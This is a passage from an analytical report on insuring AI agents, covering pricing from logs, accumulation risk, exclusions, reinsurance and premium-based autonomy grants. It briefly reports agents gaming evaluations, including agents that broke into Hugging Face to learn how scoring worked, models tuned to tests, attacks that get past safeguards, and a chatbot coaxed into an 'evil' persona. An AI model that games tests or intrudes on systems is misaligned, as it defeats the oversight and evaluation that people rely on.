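B is the largest possible claim, R is the upper limit on the size of the measurements taken from a log, d is the number of those measurements, and Δ is the reduction in squared pricing error that the logs make possible. A defined role keeps d small. If the insurer takes five measurements per action and the refund agent never needs more than ten actions, d is at most 50. Under the formula, if the largest possible claim doubles and the logs are no more informative than before, the insurer needs 16 times as many tasks.

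The theorem gives conditions under which an insurer has enough data, but it does not prove that an insurer cannot price a general-purpose agent. It also assumes that tasks are independent, so it does not apply when one flaw affects thousands of refunds. Xu and colleagues accept that an actuary could compress a general-purpose agent's logs into a few measurements. Their stronger, practical argument is that a claims adjuster has to be able to verify why a task received its price, and the customer has to know which activities the premium covers.

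They would therefore not extend ordinary insurance to open-ended exploration, self-improving systems or agents that set themselves new goals. A major model upgrade, or a move from coding into medical or financial decisions, would require a new assessment.

### Gallagher Re's objection

Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that current evaluations of AI models are unfit for underwriting. Pocock writes in *Anthropic's Fourth Way* that insurers need to understand how models behave in practice, and that benchmarking will have to change significantly. Rosanes (2026) reports Pocock's reasoning in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Benchmarks indicate what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether many could fail together. Developers also shape their models around the tests, which can inflate the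 scores. If they all tune to the same narrow tests, their models may become more alike and so more likely to fail together.

Pocock also warns that insurers who cannot have a model independently evaluated will charge for their own uncertainty instead of the actual risk. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos model only to a vetted group of partners. The UK's AI Security Institute did run hacking tests on Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got similar results on the same tests, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. But a government test of hacking ability is little help in pricing insurance for an agent that handles refunds.

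Much of this objection concerns benchmarks, and Trout and colleagues agree that those are a poor basis for pricing a specific deployment. Gallagher Re wants tests with realistic and hostile inputs, repeated as models change, and Trout and colleagues propose similar tests. The airline can also test its own agent without special access to the underlying model. Zhu's view is that developers' evaluations help insurers see how losses could arise, though they are not loss experience.

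The objection is harder to answer for failures that many companies share. A good test of one agent does not show whether a thousand agents would fail on the same day. A discount for high scores would also give developers a reason to prepare for the insurer's test, just as they do for benchmarks. Agents may do this themselves. METR thought that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how an evaluation's scoring worked. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new cases each time and keeping them secret.

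### Do test scores predict claims?

Without a published claims record, outsiders cannot check whether an agent's test score predicts the claims insurers later pay. Cyber insurers face a similar question about external scans of a company's security. In *External Scanning for Insurance*, Georgiou, Pocock and Poynter (2022) studied such scans and expected technology to play a key role in cyber insurance without replacing traditional underwriting.

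Insurers could directly study whether test scores predict AI agents' claims. They would give every agent in a class the same test when its policy began, and hide the scores from the underwriters who set the price. After a year, they would compare paid claims per million actions for agents with high and low scores. If underwriters saw the scores, they might turn away low-scoring agents, and the insurers would never learn how many claims those agents would have caused.

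For routine losses, the study could be small. Suppose each policy is the size of the airline's, with 12 expected claims a year, and the agents in the high-scoring half cause 20 percent fewer claims than the others. Following about 60 policies for one year would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If claims came in batches of ten, the study would need about 600 policies. For agents that average one claim per 50 million actions, it would need nearly 12,000 policies.

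### When one firm tests, certifies and insures

A certificate showing that an auditor has checked an agent's controls can save an underwriter time, but it isn't enough to set the price. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent trading for a brokerage is a very different risk from one that summarizes a law firm's internal documents.

AIUC both certifies and insures agents, and it led the report that recommends pricing from tests. This creates a conflict of interest. A certifier can earn more by passing more applicants, and one that also sells insurance gains potential customers. AIUC might favor its own certificate over an equally good one from a competitor. After a loss, it might have to judge whether the airline had followed the standard, and a finding against the airline could save AIUC from paying the claim.

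One advantage of having the same firm certify and insure agents is that it loses money when it passes an unsafe one, unlike a certifier that earns only fees. Trout and colleagues see insurers' financial stakes as a key way to align the incentives of evaluators and auditors. But this works only if the certifying firm bears a substantial share of the losses. If it earns a commission and passes the claims on to other insurers, it still profits from selling more policies, and those insurers need their own evidence that its tests are sound.

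Insurers have been involved in testing since at least 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to manage the new hazards of electricity. A testing body that many insurers share has less reason to help any one of them sell policies.

Trout and colleagues recommend accreditation for third-party auditors. An accredited auditor could repeat a sample of AIUC's tests without knowing the original results, and AIUC could publish how many applicants fail. If almost all applicants pass, the certificate does little to help an underwriter tell good risks from bad ones.

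## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

An insurer can afford the airline's mistaken refunds because most of its other policyholders have no large claim that year. That protection fails when one cause produces claims on many policies at once, a danger called accumulation risk. Property insurers face it when a hurricane hits a whole coast. AI agents at unrelated companies can fail together because they often use the same models and data centers and are subject to the same laws.

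### How one cause reaches many policies

A single point of failure is a supplier or component on which many policyholders depend. The clearest examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the model providers behind over 80 percent of deployments. Trout and colleagues also estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing that agents use. If an update to a model made the airline's agent too willing to believe customers, it could do the same to agents at hotels and retailers. Their insurer would receive claims from all of them for losses in the same week.

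A model can also become unavailable even if it has no flaw. In June 2026 the U.S. government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model three days after release, and the model did not return until July 1, according to *AI Catastrophe Risk* by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum. Their employer, CyberCube, sells risk models to insurers. Any company whose agents depended on Fable 5 would have had to switch models or stop work.

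Most developers keep backup models, which help more with outages than with wrong answers. Software can easily detect that a model has stopped responding, but a model that approves too many refunds still responds normally, so its errors are harder to detect.

A single outside event, such as a court ruling, can cause losses for many policyholders even if their agents come from different suppliers. If an appeals court held that a person must review every refused refund, airlines could be sued whichever model they used. Trout and colleagues note that American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of unexpected changes in legal doctrine.

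A vulnerability common to nearly all agents would have a similar effect. For example, an attacker might find a message that gets past every leading model's safeguards, or a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has caused a major loss. Better tools can also let attackers hit many targets without a shared vulnerability of this kind. In early 2026 an attacker used AI to find and break into more than 600 Fortinet security devices in at least 55 countries. Laux and colleagues report that the attacker exploited weak login credentials, not a flaw in the devices.

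Losses can also arise from how agents interact, even if each works as its owner intended. Suppose customers' personal AI agents share the wording that gets refunds approved, and airlines' agents treat the growing number of approvals as evidence that such requests are valid. Each approval would then make the next one more likely. Something like this happened on a small scale with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users coaxed it into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online, where the chatbot found them and became easier to coax.

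Trout and colleagues compare the danger to stock market crashes in which trading programs react to one another. They say that such episodes among AI agents have been brief and have not caused catastrophic losses, and estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study them full-time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated on a large scale, but they came from one company's test and attacked a single victim.

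### Why adding policies stops helping

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If the losses are independent, the number of claims has a variance of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9.9, and a standard deviation of the square root of 9.9, or about 3.1 claims ($3.1 million). In most years the insurer will pay between $7 million and $13 million.

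Now suppose that all 1,000 agents use the same model. In 1 percent of years, the model has a defect that raises every policy's chance of a loss to 30 percent. In all other years the chance is 0.707 percent, which keeps the long-run average at 1 percent:

0.99 × 0.707% + 0.01 × 30% = 1%

The expected cost is still $10 million a year. But an ordinary year now costs about $7 million and a defect year about $300 million, and the standard deviation rises to about $29 million.

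Adding more policies would barely help. The average cost per policy is $7,071 in an ordinary year, $300,000 in a defect year and $10,000 over the long run. The variance that comes from the difference between ordinary and defect years is:

0.99 × (10,000 − 7,071)² + 0.01 × (300,000 − 10,000)² ≈ 849 million

Its square root is about $29,100 per policy, almost three times the expected cost. The number of policies does not appear in the calculation because a defect year is bad for all of them. The variance of the average cost per policy is:

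variance = v ÷ N + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

Here v is the variance of one policy's cost within a given kind of year, averaged over ordinary and defect years, and N is the number of policies. q is the probability of a defect year, and m₁ and m₀ are the average costs per policy in defect and ordinary years. As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second stays the same. Xu and colleagues give the second term as the limit for agents exposed to a common model failure.

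| Number of policies | Standard deviation per policy, independent losses | Standard deviation per policy, shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9,950 | $30,660 |
| 1,000 | $3,150 | $29,300 |
| 10,000 | $990 | $29,160 |
| 100,000 | $310 | $29,150 |

The correlation between any two policies is only about 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always have losses together. Even this weak correlation can lead to losses for many policyholders at once, because it links every policy to all the others.

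An insurer can reduce the problem by covering companies that use different models. If it split the 1,000 policies evenly among three providers whose defects were unrelated, a year with one defect would cost about $105 million instead of $300 million. Such years would be about three times as common, but the standard deviation of annual losses would fall from $29 million to $17 million.

This works only if the suppliers are separate. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which examines insurers' own use of AI, points out that buying from several vendors does not diversify the risk if they all build on the same model. Similarly, two customer-service agents from competing developers may run on the same version of the same model. Using several providers also does not protect against a court ruling that applies to every agent.

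### Common-shock and copula models

The defect-year calculation is a simple common-shock model. The actuary chooses a shared event, its probability and its effect on each policy, and adds the resulting losses to the ordinary losses. Anyone can check the assumptions, but the model leaves out every event the actuary did not think of.

A copula links policies mathematically without naming the event that connects them. In the widely used Gaussian version, every policy gets a score each year:

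score = √ρ × shared factor + √(1 − ρ) × own factor

Both factors are random draws from a bell curve. All policies share one factor, and each has its own value of the other. A policy has a claim if its score falls in the lowest 1 percent of possible scores. The higher ρ is, the more closely the policies' scores move together.

Setting ρ to about 0.42 gives this model the same expected cost, standard deviation and correlation between any two policies as the defect-year model. The two models still give different estimates of how bad the worst years would be.

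| | Independent losses | Common shock | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3 million | $29 million | $29 million |
| 1-in-20-year loss | $15 million | $12 million | $50 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $19 million | $300 million | $195 million |
| 1-in-1,000-year loss | $21 million | $319 million | $340 million |

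The common-shock portfolio has a smaller 1-in-20-year loss than the independent one, because its ordinary years are better. The copula spreads the risk over years of different severity, so moderately bad years are more common. An insurer that chose the copula when the common-shock model was correct would underestimate its 1-in-200-year loss by about $105 million. Under other copulas, such as the Student t, many policies are more likely to have extreme losses together. No claims record for agents has been published, so the choice of model depends on judgment about how agents fail.

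### Disaster scenarios

Insurers usually approach this judgment through scenarios. They describe an event, work out which policyholders it would affect and estimate the claims they would have to pay. In an invented example, an insurer with 1,000 policyholders considers a flawed model update. Of those policyholders, 600 use the affected model, and half of those let agents make payments without approval. A fifth of these 300 companies have no firm cap on payments, so 60 of them lose $1 million each, for a total of $60 million.

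The least reliable number is probably the share without a firm cap. If it were three-fifths instead of one-fifth, the cost would be $180 million. Laux and colleagues observe that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but cannot easily show what for. They also doubt questionnaires, because companies change their use of AI so quickly that even honest answers are likely to be wrong or incomplete.

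In *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, Lloyd's requires every syndicate (an underwriting group in the London insurance market) to report its estimated losses from a set of compulsory events. In their capital returns, syndicates also report their average and 1-in-200-year losses from non-natural catastrophes.

Lloyd's also publishes scenarios for risks to the whole economy. Its pandemic scenario, produced with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, estimated global economic losses, not insurance claims, at $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion over five years, depending on severity. Lloyd's (2024) put the central figure at $13.6 trillion.

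No comparable scenario with loss estimates for AI agents appears to be public. CyberCube's framework, released around the start of September 2026, sorts AI losses into six families, from copyright disputes to failures in the AI supply chain, but gives no probabilities or loss figures. It also includes a blank grid of the six families against eleven types of policy for insurers to fill in. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, calls the grid the most useful page in the report because the answers depend on each insurer's policy wording. Completing it would show an insurer which of its policies might pay, but not how much they would pay.

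Trout and colleagues also want risk modelers to estimate the probable maximum loss for each AI scenario, which is the loss an insurer expects to exceed only rarely, such as once in 100 or 250 years. The measure leaves out anything rarer than the chosen threshold. If the defect in the 1,000-policy example came once in 250 years instead of once in 100, the 1-in-200-year loss would be only about $19 million, even though a $300 million year would still be possible.

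### What the capital costs

Insurers charge for accumulation risk mainly through the cost of the capital they must hold against it. Suppose an insurer needs enough capital to cover the gap between its expected losses and its 1-in-200-year loss, and investors want a 10 percent return. If losses are independent, it holds $9 million, and the return adds $900 to each premium. Under the common-shock model, it holds $290 million, and the return adds $29,000. Before expenses, the premium rises from $10,900 to $39,000, although the expected loss per policy is $10,000 in both cases.

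Few companies would pay $39,000 to insure an expected loss of $10,000. Leung, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) that the failure of a widely used model doesn't meet the usual conditions for private insurance, because the losses are not independent and buyers would not accept a premium high enough to cover the worst case. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not easily price a provider's mistake that affects many companies.

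The $39,000 figure assumes that the insurer sells only AI coverage. A large insurer also covers houses, cars and ships, and a model defect and a major earthquake are unlikely to occur in the same year. The insurer can therefore hold some of the same capital against both, which lowers the charge for each. How much it saves depends on the size of its AI business relative to the rest.

Leung and colleagues also describe the maximum loss as unbounded, because the number of companies using a model keeps growing. That is true of the economic loss, but policy limits cap what an insurer owes. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with an overall limit of $1 million, can owe at most $1 billion in claims, provided that legal costs count toward the limit.

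### Limits and exclusions for model-provider failure

The simplest way for an insurer to reduce this exposure is to cover less. It can put an aggregate limit on each policy, which caps the total it will pay that policyholder in a year. It can set a lower limit, called a sublimit, for losses that begin with a model provider, or exclude those losses altogether. It can also restrict how many policies it sells to users of any one provider, although this may mean turning away good customers.

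The table shows the 1,000-policy example under three sets of terms. It uses the common-shock model and assumes that the insurer can tell which claims the defect caused.

| Cover for a shared model defect | Insurer's cost in a defect year | Left with policyholders | Premium per policy before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, up to $1 million | $300 million | None | $39,000 |
| Sublimit of $250,000 | $80 million | $220 million | $15,000 |
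| Excluded | $7 million | $293 million | $7,900 |

The exclusion removes only 29 percent of expected losses but cuts the premium by 80 percent, because the insurer no longer needs capital for a defect year. This helps explain why insurers find such exclusions attractive. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of upstream model providers until insurers can cover the accumulation risk.

The airline pays a lower premium but has a serious gap in its cover. It is uninsured against a failure it has little power to prevent, since it cannot inspect or repair the provider's model. The provider is unlikely to pay for the uninsured loss. Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim liability for consequential damages, such as a customer's lost business. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise to defend customers against some legal claims, but Leung and colleagues describe these promises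 as narrow.

Exclusions can also lead to disputes about cause. Suppose the airline removes its cap on refunds, and the next month a model update makes its agent too generous. The insurer would blame the update, and the airline would argue that the missing cap caused most of the loss. If the policy excludes large-scale outages, it also has to define how many users must be affected and for how long.

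Sublimits are a compromise between excluding a risk and covering it up to the policy's full limit. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen that recommends narrowly defined cover, conservative limits and prices based on scenarios. The study considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses manageable, but failures that affect many organizations much harder to insure.

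### Passing the risk to reinsurers and investors

An insurer that wants to offer full cover can buy reinsurance. Zhu recommends two kinds for early AI business. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of premiums and losses. A 50 percent quota share would halve the insurer's cost in a defect year to $150 million, but the insurer would also give up half of its premiums, less a commission. Under aggregate excess-of-loss cover, the reinsurer pays once the year's total claims pass an agreed amount. If the reinsurer paid up to $200 million of claims above the first $100 million, the insurer would bear about $100 million in a defect year.

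The reinsurer's expected cost for the excess-of-loss cover is only about $2 million a year, because the cover pays nothing in ordinary years. But if the reinsurer had to set aside $200 million of capital for this contract alone, a 10 percent return on that capital would cost another $20 million a year. Reinsurance is cheaper than holding capital directly only because a reinsurer can use the same capital to support hurricane, earthquake and other cover around the world.

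This advantage shrinks if the reinsurer sells the same AI cover to many insurers. If ten insurers had identical portfolios that depended on one model, all ten would claim in the same year and the reinsurer would owe about $2 billion. It therefore needs to know which models its customers' policyholders use. Cyber reinsurance is often quota share that closely follows the original policies' wording, so reinsurers may also be taking on AI losses that those policies never mention.

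Investors could take some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds. They would earn interest but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster occurred. Such bonds need a trigger that everyone can observe, and Leung and colleagues say the market has not agreed on one for AI. For example, a bond triggered by a 12-hour outage might pay out even though most agents had switched to backups, but it would pay nothing if a model stayed online and approved bad refunds for a week. This mismatch between the payout and the actual loss is called basis risk.

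Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers such losses across many insurers. They expect the market to begin with promises from providers and better backup arrangements, followed by mutual insurance groups. They rank a government backstop last. They predict more sublimits and exclusions for provider failures in the near term.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The closest precedent for a bad model update is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows, and computers that installed it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

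Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and helps insure outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. It expected insurance to pay 10 to 20 percent of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube's early estimate of worldwide insured losses under cyber policies was $400 million to $1.5 billion. The $5.4 billion figure omits smaller companies and those in other countries, so it is not directly comparable with CyberCube's. All of these figures are modeled estimates, not totals of paid claims.

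Insurers paid a small share of the losses largely because of the terms of their policies. Many large companies had high deductibles, and their coverage limits were low compared with the cost of a long outage. Cyber policies also commonly cover lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, so companies that recovered quickly had little or nothing to claim.

The outage did not destabilize the cyber insurance market. American cyber insurers' average loss ratio was only 49 percent in 2024. Even the top of CyberCube's range is about a tenth the size of the global cyber insurance market, which Reuters put at nearly $15 billion in 2025, citing Munich Re.

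A faulty AI model might be harder to contain than CrowdStrike's faulty update, which customers noticed within minutes because their screens went blue. An agent that overpays customers gives no such signal, and OpenAI took a week to reverse its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A waiting period would give insurers little protection, because the loss comes from what the agent does while it is running.

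A model outage could also disrupt the insurers handling the resulting claims. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* warns that insurers using the same model to read claim documents could all have to delay payments if it became unavailable. The airline might then have to wait for payment from an insurer disrupted by the same outage.

### How large the risk is today

Trout and colleagues consider accumulation risk from AI agents low or manageable for now, mainly because insurers exclude large failures at model providers and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. They add that fast patching helps, since developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so old flaws don't last long. Researchers found most of the known vulnerabilities before criminals used them on a large scale.

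But by their own estimate, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, which has no such exclusions. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most of the market had not declared a position on AI. RAND's report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identifies five mechanisms through which AI could produce accumulation losses across different lines of insurance. The low limits on dedicated AI policies are therefore a poor guide to how much the whole industry could owe. Silent policies also have limits and deductibles, but their insurers did not choose them with a model failure in mind.

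The exposure is also growing quickly. Companies' spending on leading AI models grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, who expect larger and more interconnected networks of agents to raise the cost of a shared failure. They think private insurers could handle, with difficulty, catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Baiju Devani of Armilla, which sells AI insurance, said AI would cause systemic losses sooner or later when the company released a report with the reinsurance broker Lockton Re. Armilla and AIUC both gain if companies worry about gaps in their existing policies.

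Insurers could narrow the uncertainty before a disaster. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents relies on the same model providers, cloud companies or tools. An insurer could begin by asking each policyholder which models its agents use and what the agents are allowed to do. It could then add up the limits of all the policies that depend on each provider, including cyber and professional liability policies that don't mention AI. The total would be the most the insurer could owe if that provider failed.

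## Using premiums to decide what an agent may do without approval

A company that deploys an agent has to decide which of its actions a person must approve first. The airline could let its agent pay refunds of up to $500 and require a clerk to approve larger ones. An autonomy grant is permission for an agent to take a class of actions without approval. Many companies are cautious with these grants, partly because a human signature makes somebody accountable for a costly mistake. Xu and colleagues consider this caution reasonable for high-risk actions, but say that it weakens the economic case for automation when it becomes the default.

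Insurance premiums could replace this caution with a price. The insurer would charge extra for each autonomy grant, based on the losses it expects when nobody checks the agent's work. A good record would lower the charge and a bad one would raise it. The deployer would then grant autonomy whenever:

benefit > added premium + cost of controls + uninsured risk

Xu and colleagues propose essentially the same test for whether a company should automate a task at all. The benefit is mainly the wages and time the company saves. Controls include logging and payment caps. Uninsured risk consists of the deductible, excluded losses and any harm above the policy limit.

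The main advantage is that each side judges what it knows best. The insurer sees losses at many companies and loses money if it underestimates them, so it has good reason to estimate them accurately. The airline knows what faster refunds are worth to it. Permissions can also change with the evidence, whereas a fixed rule requiring a person to approve every payment would treat reliable and careless agents the same.

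### A refund and a bank transfer

In an example with invented figures, a human review costs $2 and catches every error. One agent pays refunds to corporate customers, whose bookings are larger than average, and another sends bank transfers to suppliers.

| | Refund | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error without review | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of an error | $5,000 | $1 million |
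| Expected cost per action | $0.50 | $10 |
| Cost of review per action | $2 | $2 |
| Losses per million actions without review | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Cost of reviewing a million actions | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cheaper choice | Drop review | Keep review |

The transfer agent needs a reviewer and the other agent does not, even though the transfer agent makes a tenth as many errors. A company that granted autonomy to its most accurate agents first would make the wrong decision about both.

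Neither answer depends on a precise estimate. The refund error rate would have to be four times as high before review was worth its cost, and the transfer error rate would have to fall by four-fifths before review stopped being worth it. The insurer's expenses and profit don't change the answers either. At the loss ratios in the airline's two sample premiums (68 percent for frequent small losses and 55 percent for rare large ones), the insurer would charge about $0.74 per refund and $18 per transfer. Dropping review of refunds would still leave $1.26 of the $2 saving to pay for controls and uninsured risk.

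A good record could in principle earn the transfer agent its autonomy, but it would take a long time. The estimated error rate would have to fall to 1 in 500,000, ignoring the insurer's expenses. If the insurer starts from a Gamma(2, 200,000) prior, with exposure counted in single transfers, the agent needs 800,000 transfers without an error:

2 ÷ (200,000 + 800,000) = 1 in 500,000

The evidence would have to come from the reviewers' logs, not from claims. Reviewing 800,000 transfers would cost $1.6 million. If the company replaced the agent's model partway through, the insurer would give less weight to the earlier transfers, and the agent would need more than 800,000.

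Granting autonomy for part of the work is usually cheaper than granting it for all or none. Suppose the largest 5 percent of transfers account for 90 percent of the expected loss. Reviewing only those costs $0.10 per transfer, averaged over all transfers, and leaves $1 of expected loss. The total is $1.10, compared with $2 for reviewing every transfer and $10 for reviewing none.

Real reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 60 percent of bad transfers, a $2 review prevents $6 of losses and is still worthwhile, but it costs more than it saves if they catch fewer than 20 percent.

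The rule misses harm that costs neither the deployer nor the insurer anything. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, nobody files a claim and the airline keeps the money. A premium can't discourage such errors, so protecting these customers would take a regulator or a court.

The rule also assumes that insurers can observe how much autonomy an agent has and how risky it is, that competition lets them charge for it, and that deployers respond to the charge.

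### Can insurers observe autonomy?

An agent's formal permissions are fairly easy to verify. For example, an insurer can ask to see whether the payment system is set to require a clerk's approval for a $700 refund. Trout and colleagues suggest underwriters ask whether a system recommends actions or executes them, how much human oversight it has, and how often people override it.

Human approval may mean very little. An airline clerk who approves 600 refunds an hour spends six seconds on each. On an insurance application, that airline could truthfully report human review, and so could one whose clerks open every booking. Trout and colleagues point out that applicants also answer questionnaires incorrectly, through misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation.

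Underwriters may be too trusting as well. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

Insurers could test reviewers by planting errors for them to catch. The rejection rate alone doesn't show how careful reviewers are, because a low rate can mean either a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. If an auditor slipped 100 bad transfers into the queue and the reviewers stopped 30, the insurer could estimate that review prevents about $3 of the $10 expected loss. The auditor would need a way to cancel the other 70 transfers before any money moved.

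An insurer also has to know which actions are risky enough to need review. Xu and colleagues tested whether an insurer can tell this from an agent's activity log. They took 1,000 real logs from coding agents, assigned each one to a type of customer, and used their pricing method to estimate the loss the logged activity might cause. They then compared several rules for deciding when to intervene, for example by having a person review the action or running it in an isolated environment. They compared the rules mainly on the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases.

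| Rule | Share of tasks with an intervention | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Set accurate premiums but never intervene | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Intervene on every deletion, database action or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow an AI panel's recommendations | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Intervene when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule cut the worst losses by 72 percent while intervening in fewer than one task in five. It matched the AI panel with well under half as many interventions. It also did better than the fixed list of dangerous actions, presumably because the same database command can be harmless at one company and ruinous at another.

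The worked example, in which a coding agent updates a company's live database, shows how the rule would work. The estimated chance of failure stays below 6 percent while the agent reads files and edits the program, then jumps to 22.6 percent when it is about to run the update. With a threshold of 15 percent for actions that are hard to reverse, the system would stop the agent before it ran the update. The researchers assume that a review at such a company costs about $80. The expected loss is $6,453, so a review would pay for itself if it prevented more than about 1.2 percent of that loss.

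However, the 72 percent figure comes from a model rather than observed losses. No reviewer examined a pending action; Xu and colleagues assumed what share of the expected loss an intervention would prevent for each type of customer. They also measured the winning rule's success with the same loss estimates it used to choose tasks. If those estimates were wrong, the rule would select the wrong tasks and still score well. The experiment makes a good case for selective review, but a company would have to run a trial with real reviewers to learn how much it saves.

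In the first row of the table, accurate premiums alone prevented no losses because the simulated customers did not change their behavior. A premium only moves the cost of an error to the insurer. It makes agents safer only if deployers respond by adding controls or withholding autonomy.

### Will competition let insurers charge for it?

Charging every company the same premium encourages companies to stop reviewing transfers. Suppose that half of an insurer's customers review their transfers and that the insurer charges all its customers $5 per transfer, ignoring expenses. A customer that reviews pays $7 per transfer, including $2 for the review, and would pay only $5 if it stopped. Once every customer has stopped, expected losses rise to $10 per transfer, and so does the premium. Each customer is then paying to insure against errors that a $2 review would have prevented, but one that starts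 reviewing again saves nothing until an insurer lowers its premium.

Competition can fix this. A rival that could verify the reviews might offer cover for $1 and win every customer willing to review. The original insurer would be left with the others and have to charge them the full $10. Xu and colleagues simulated a similar process, in which low-risk customers abandoned a flat-priced product and the premium rose toward the cost of covering the riskiest.

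But competition can also stop an insurer from charging for autonomy. In a soft market, when insurers have plenty of capital and compete hard for customers, one that asks for review logs and adds a surcharge may lose business to one that does neither. A company that makes 10,000 unreviewed transfers a year has a 74 percent chance of going three years without an error, so the less careful insurer may not discover its mistake for years. Trout and colleagues think shared standards could limit this race to the bottom by setting a minimum that every insurer expects.

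Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers can regulate their customers' behavior. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can act as private regulators and sometimes do better than the government, because they collect detailed information about risk and lose money if they misjudge it. They can charge safe customers lower premiums, leave part of each loss with the policyholder, advise on prevention and refuse to cover reckless customers. On this view, an insurer that sets a price for transfers an agent makes without approval is doing a regulator's job with more information than the regulator would have.

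Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that scholars had overstated how much insurers reduce risk, because insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to do so. An insurer can earn a good profit from a dangerous customer if the premium is high enough, and it can exclude a risk it doesn't understand instead of learning to control it. If it pays for research into safer practices, its competitors can copy the results. A customer who becomes safer on its advice can also take the improved record to another insurer.

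Their critique is weaker against the autonomy rule than against broader claims for insurance. The rule only requires insurers to charge for the losses they expect, which is in their own interest. They don't have to want safer agents, because the deployer decides whether to add a reviewer. But detailed pricing costs money, and an insurer that can make an adequate profit by basing premiums on revenue and industry may not bother to inspect permissions. That seems especially likely on a small policy. If the airline pays $44,000 a year, a $10,000 audit of its reviewers would use up most of the margin left after claims.

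Optimists often cite anesthesiology. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which anesthesiologists study insurers' files on resolved malpractice claims. They found many deaths and brain injuries in patients who had not received enough oxygen, and judged that better monitoring could have prevented a large share of them. The profession adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a clip on the finger, became routine. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths, lower premiums and expand the insurance market.

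The project's own data complicate this account. In *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006), Frederick Cheney and colleagues reported that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen steadily since 1975. The decline began before the 1986 standards and did not appear related to the spread of the new monitors. Training, drugs and equipment were also improving over the same period. A Danish trial of 20,802 patients, published in 1993, found that oximeters helped staff notice low oxygen but did not significantly reduce complications or deaths. However, even a trial of that size could miss a change in very rare deaths.

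Closed claims files also don't show how many patients had anesthesia without incident, so a falling share of severe claims could partly reflect an increase in minor ones. The project was also not the only source of the standards, since Harvard's teaching hospitals wrote an influential early set after their shared malpractice insurer grew concerned about anesthesia claims. The insurer's involvement supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, but it worked by prompting doctors to agree on a standard rather than by charging each anesthesiologist for each risky choice.

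Insurers find it easiest to insist on controls when customers can't go elsewhere. American nuclear plants buy their liability cover from a single pool of insurers, so a plant that dislikes its inspection can't move to a more lenient one. Nuclear insurers have offered premium differences of up to 40 percent, but the lack of competition makes these a poor guide to what a competitive AI market would sustain. A charge for autonomy is most likely to survive competition on large policies for high-value actions such as transfers, where an insurer that didn't charge for it would soon lose a lot of money.

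### Do employers and drivers respond to premiums?

The best evidence that experience rating changes behavior comes from workers' compensation. A large employer's premium depends heavily on its own claims, while a small employer's depends mostly on the class rate, so researchers can compare how the two groups behave.

When a state raises workers' compensation benefits, injured workers have more reason to file claims, but employers with experience rating also have more reason to prevent injuries. In a 1991 study of American manufacturing plants, *Workers' Compensation and Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, John Ruser found that higher benefits led to more reported injuries, and that the increase was smaller at larger plants. This would be expected if experience rating made employers more careful, but large employers may also be better at contesting claims, which would produce the same pattern.

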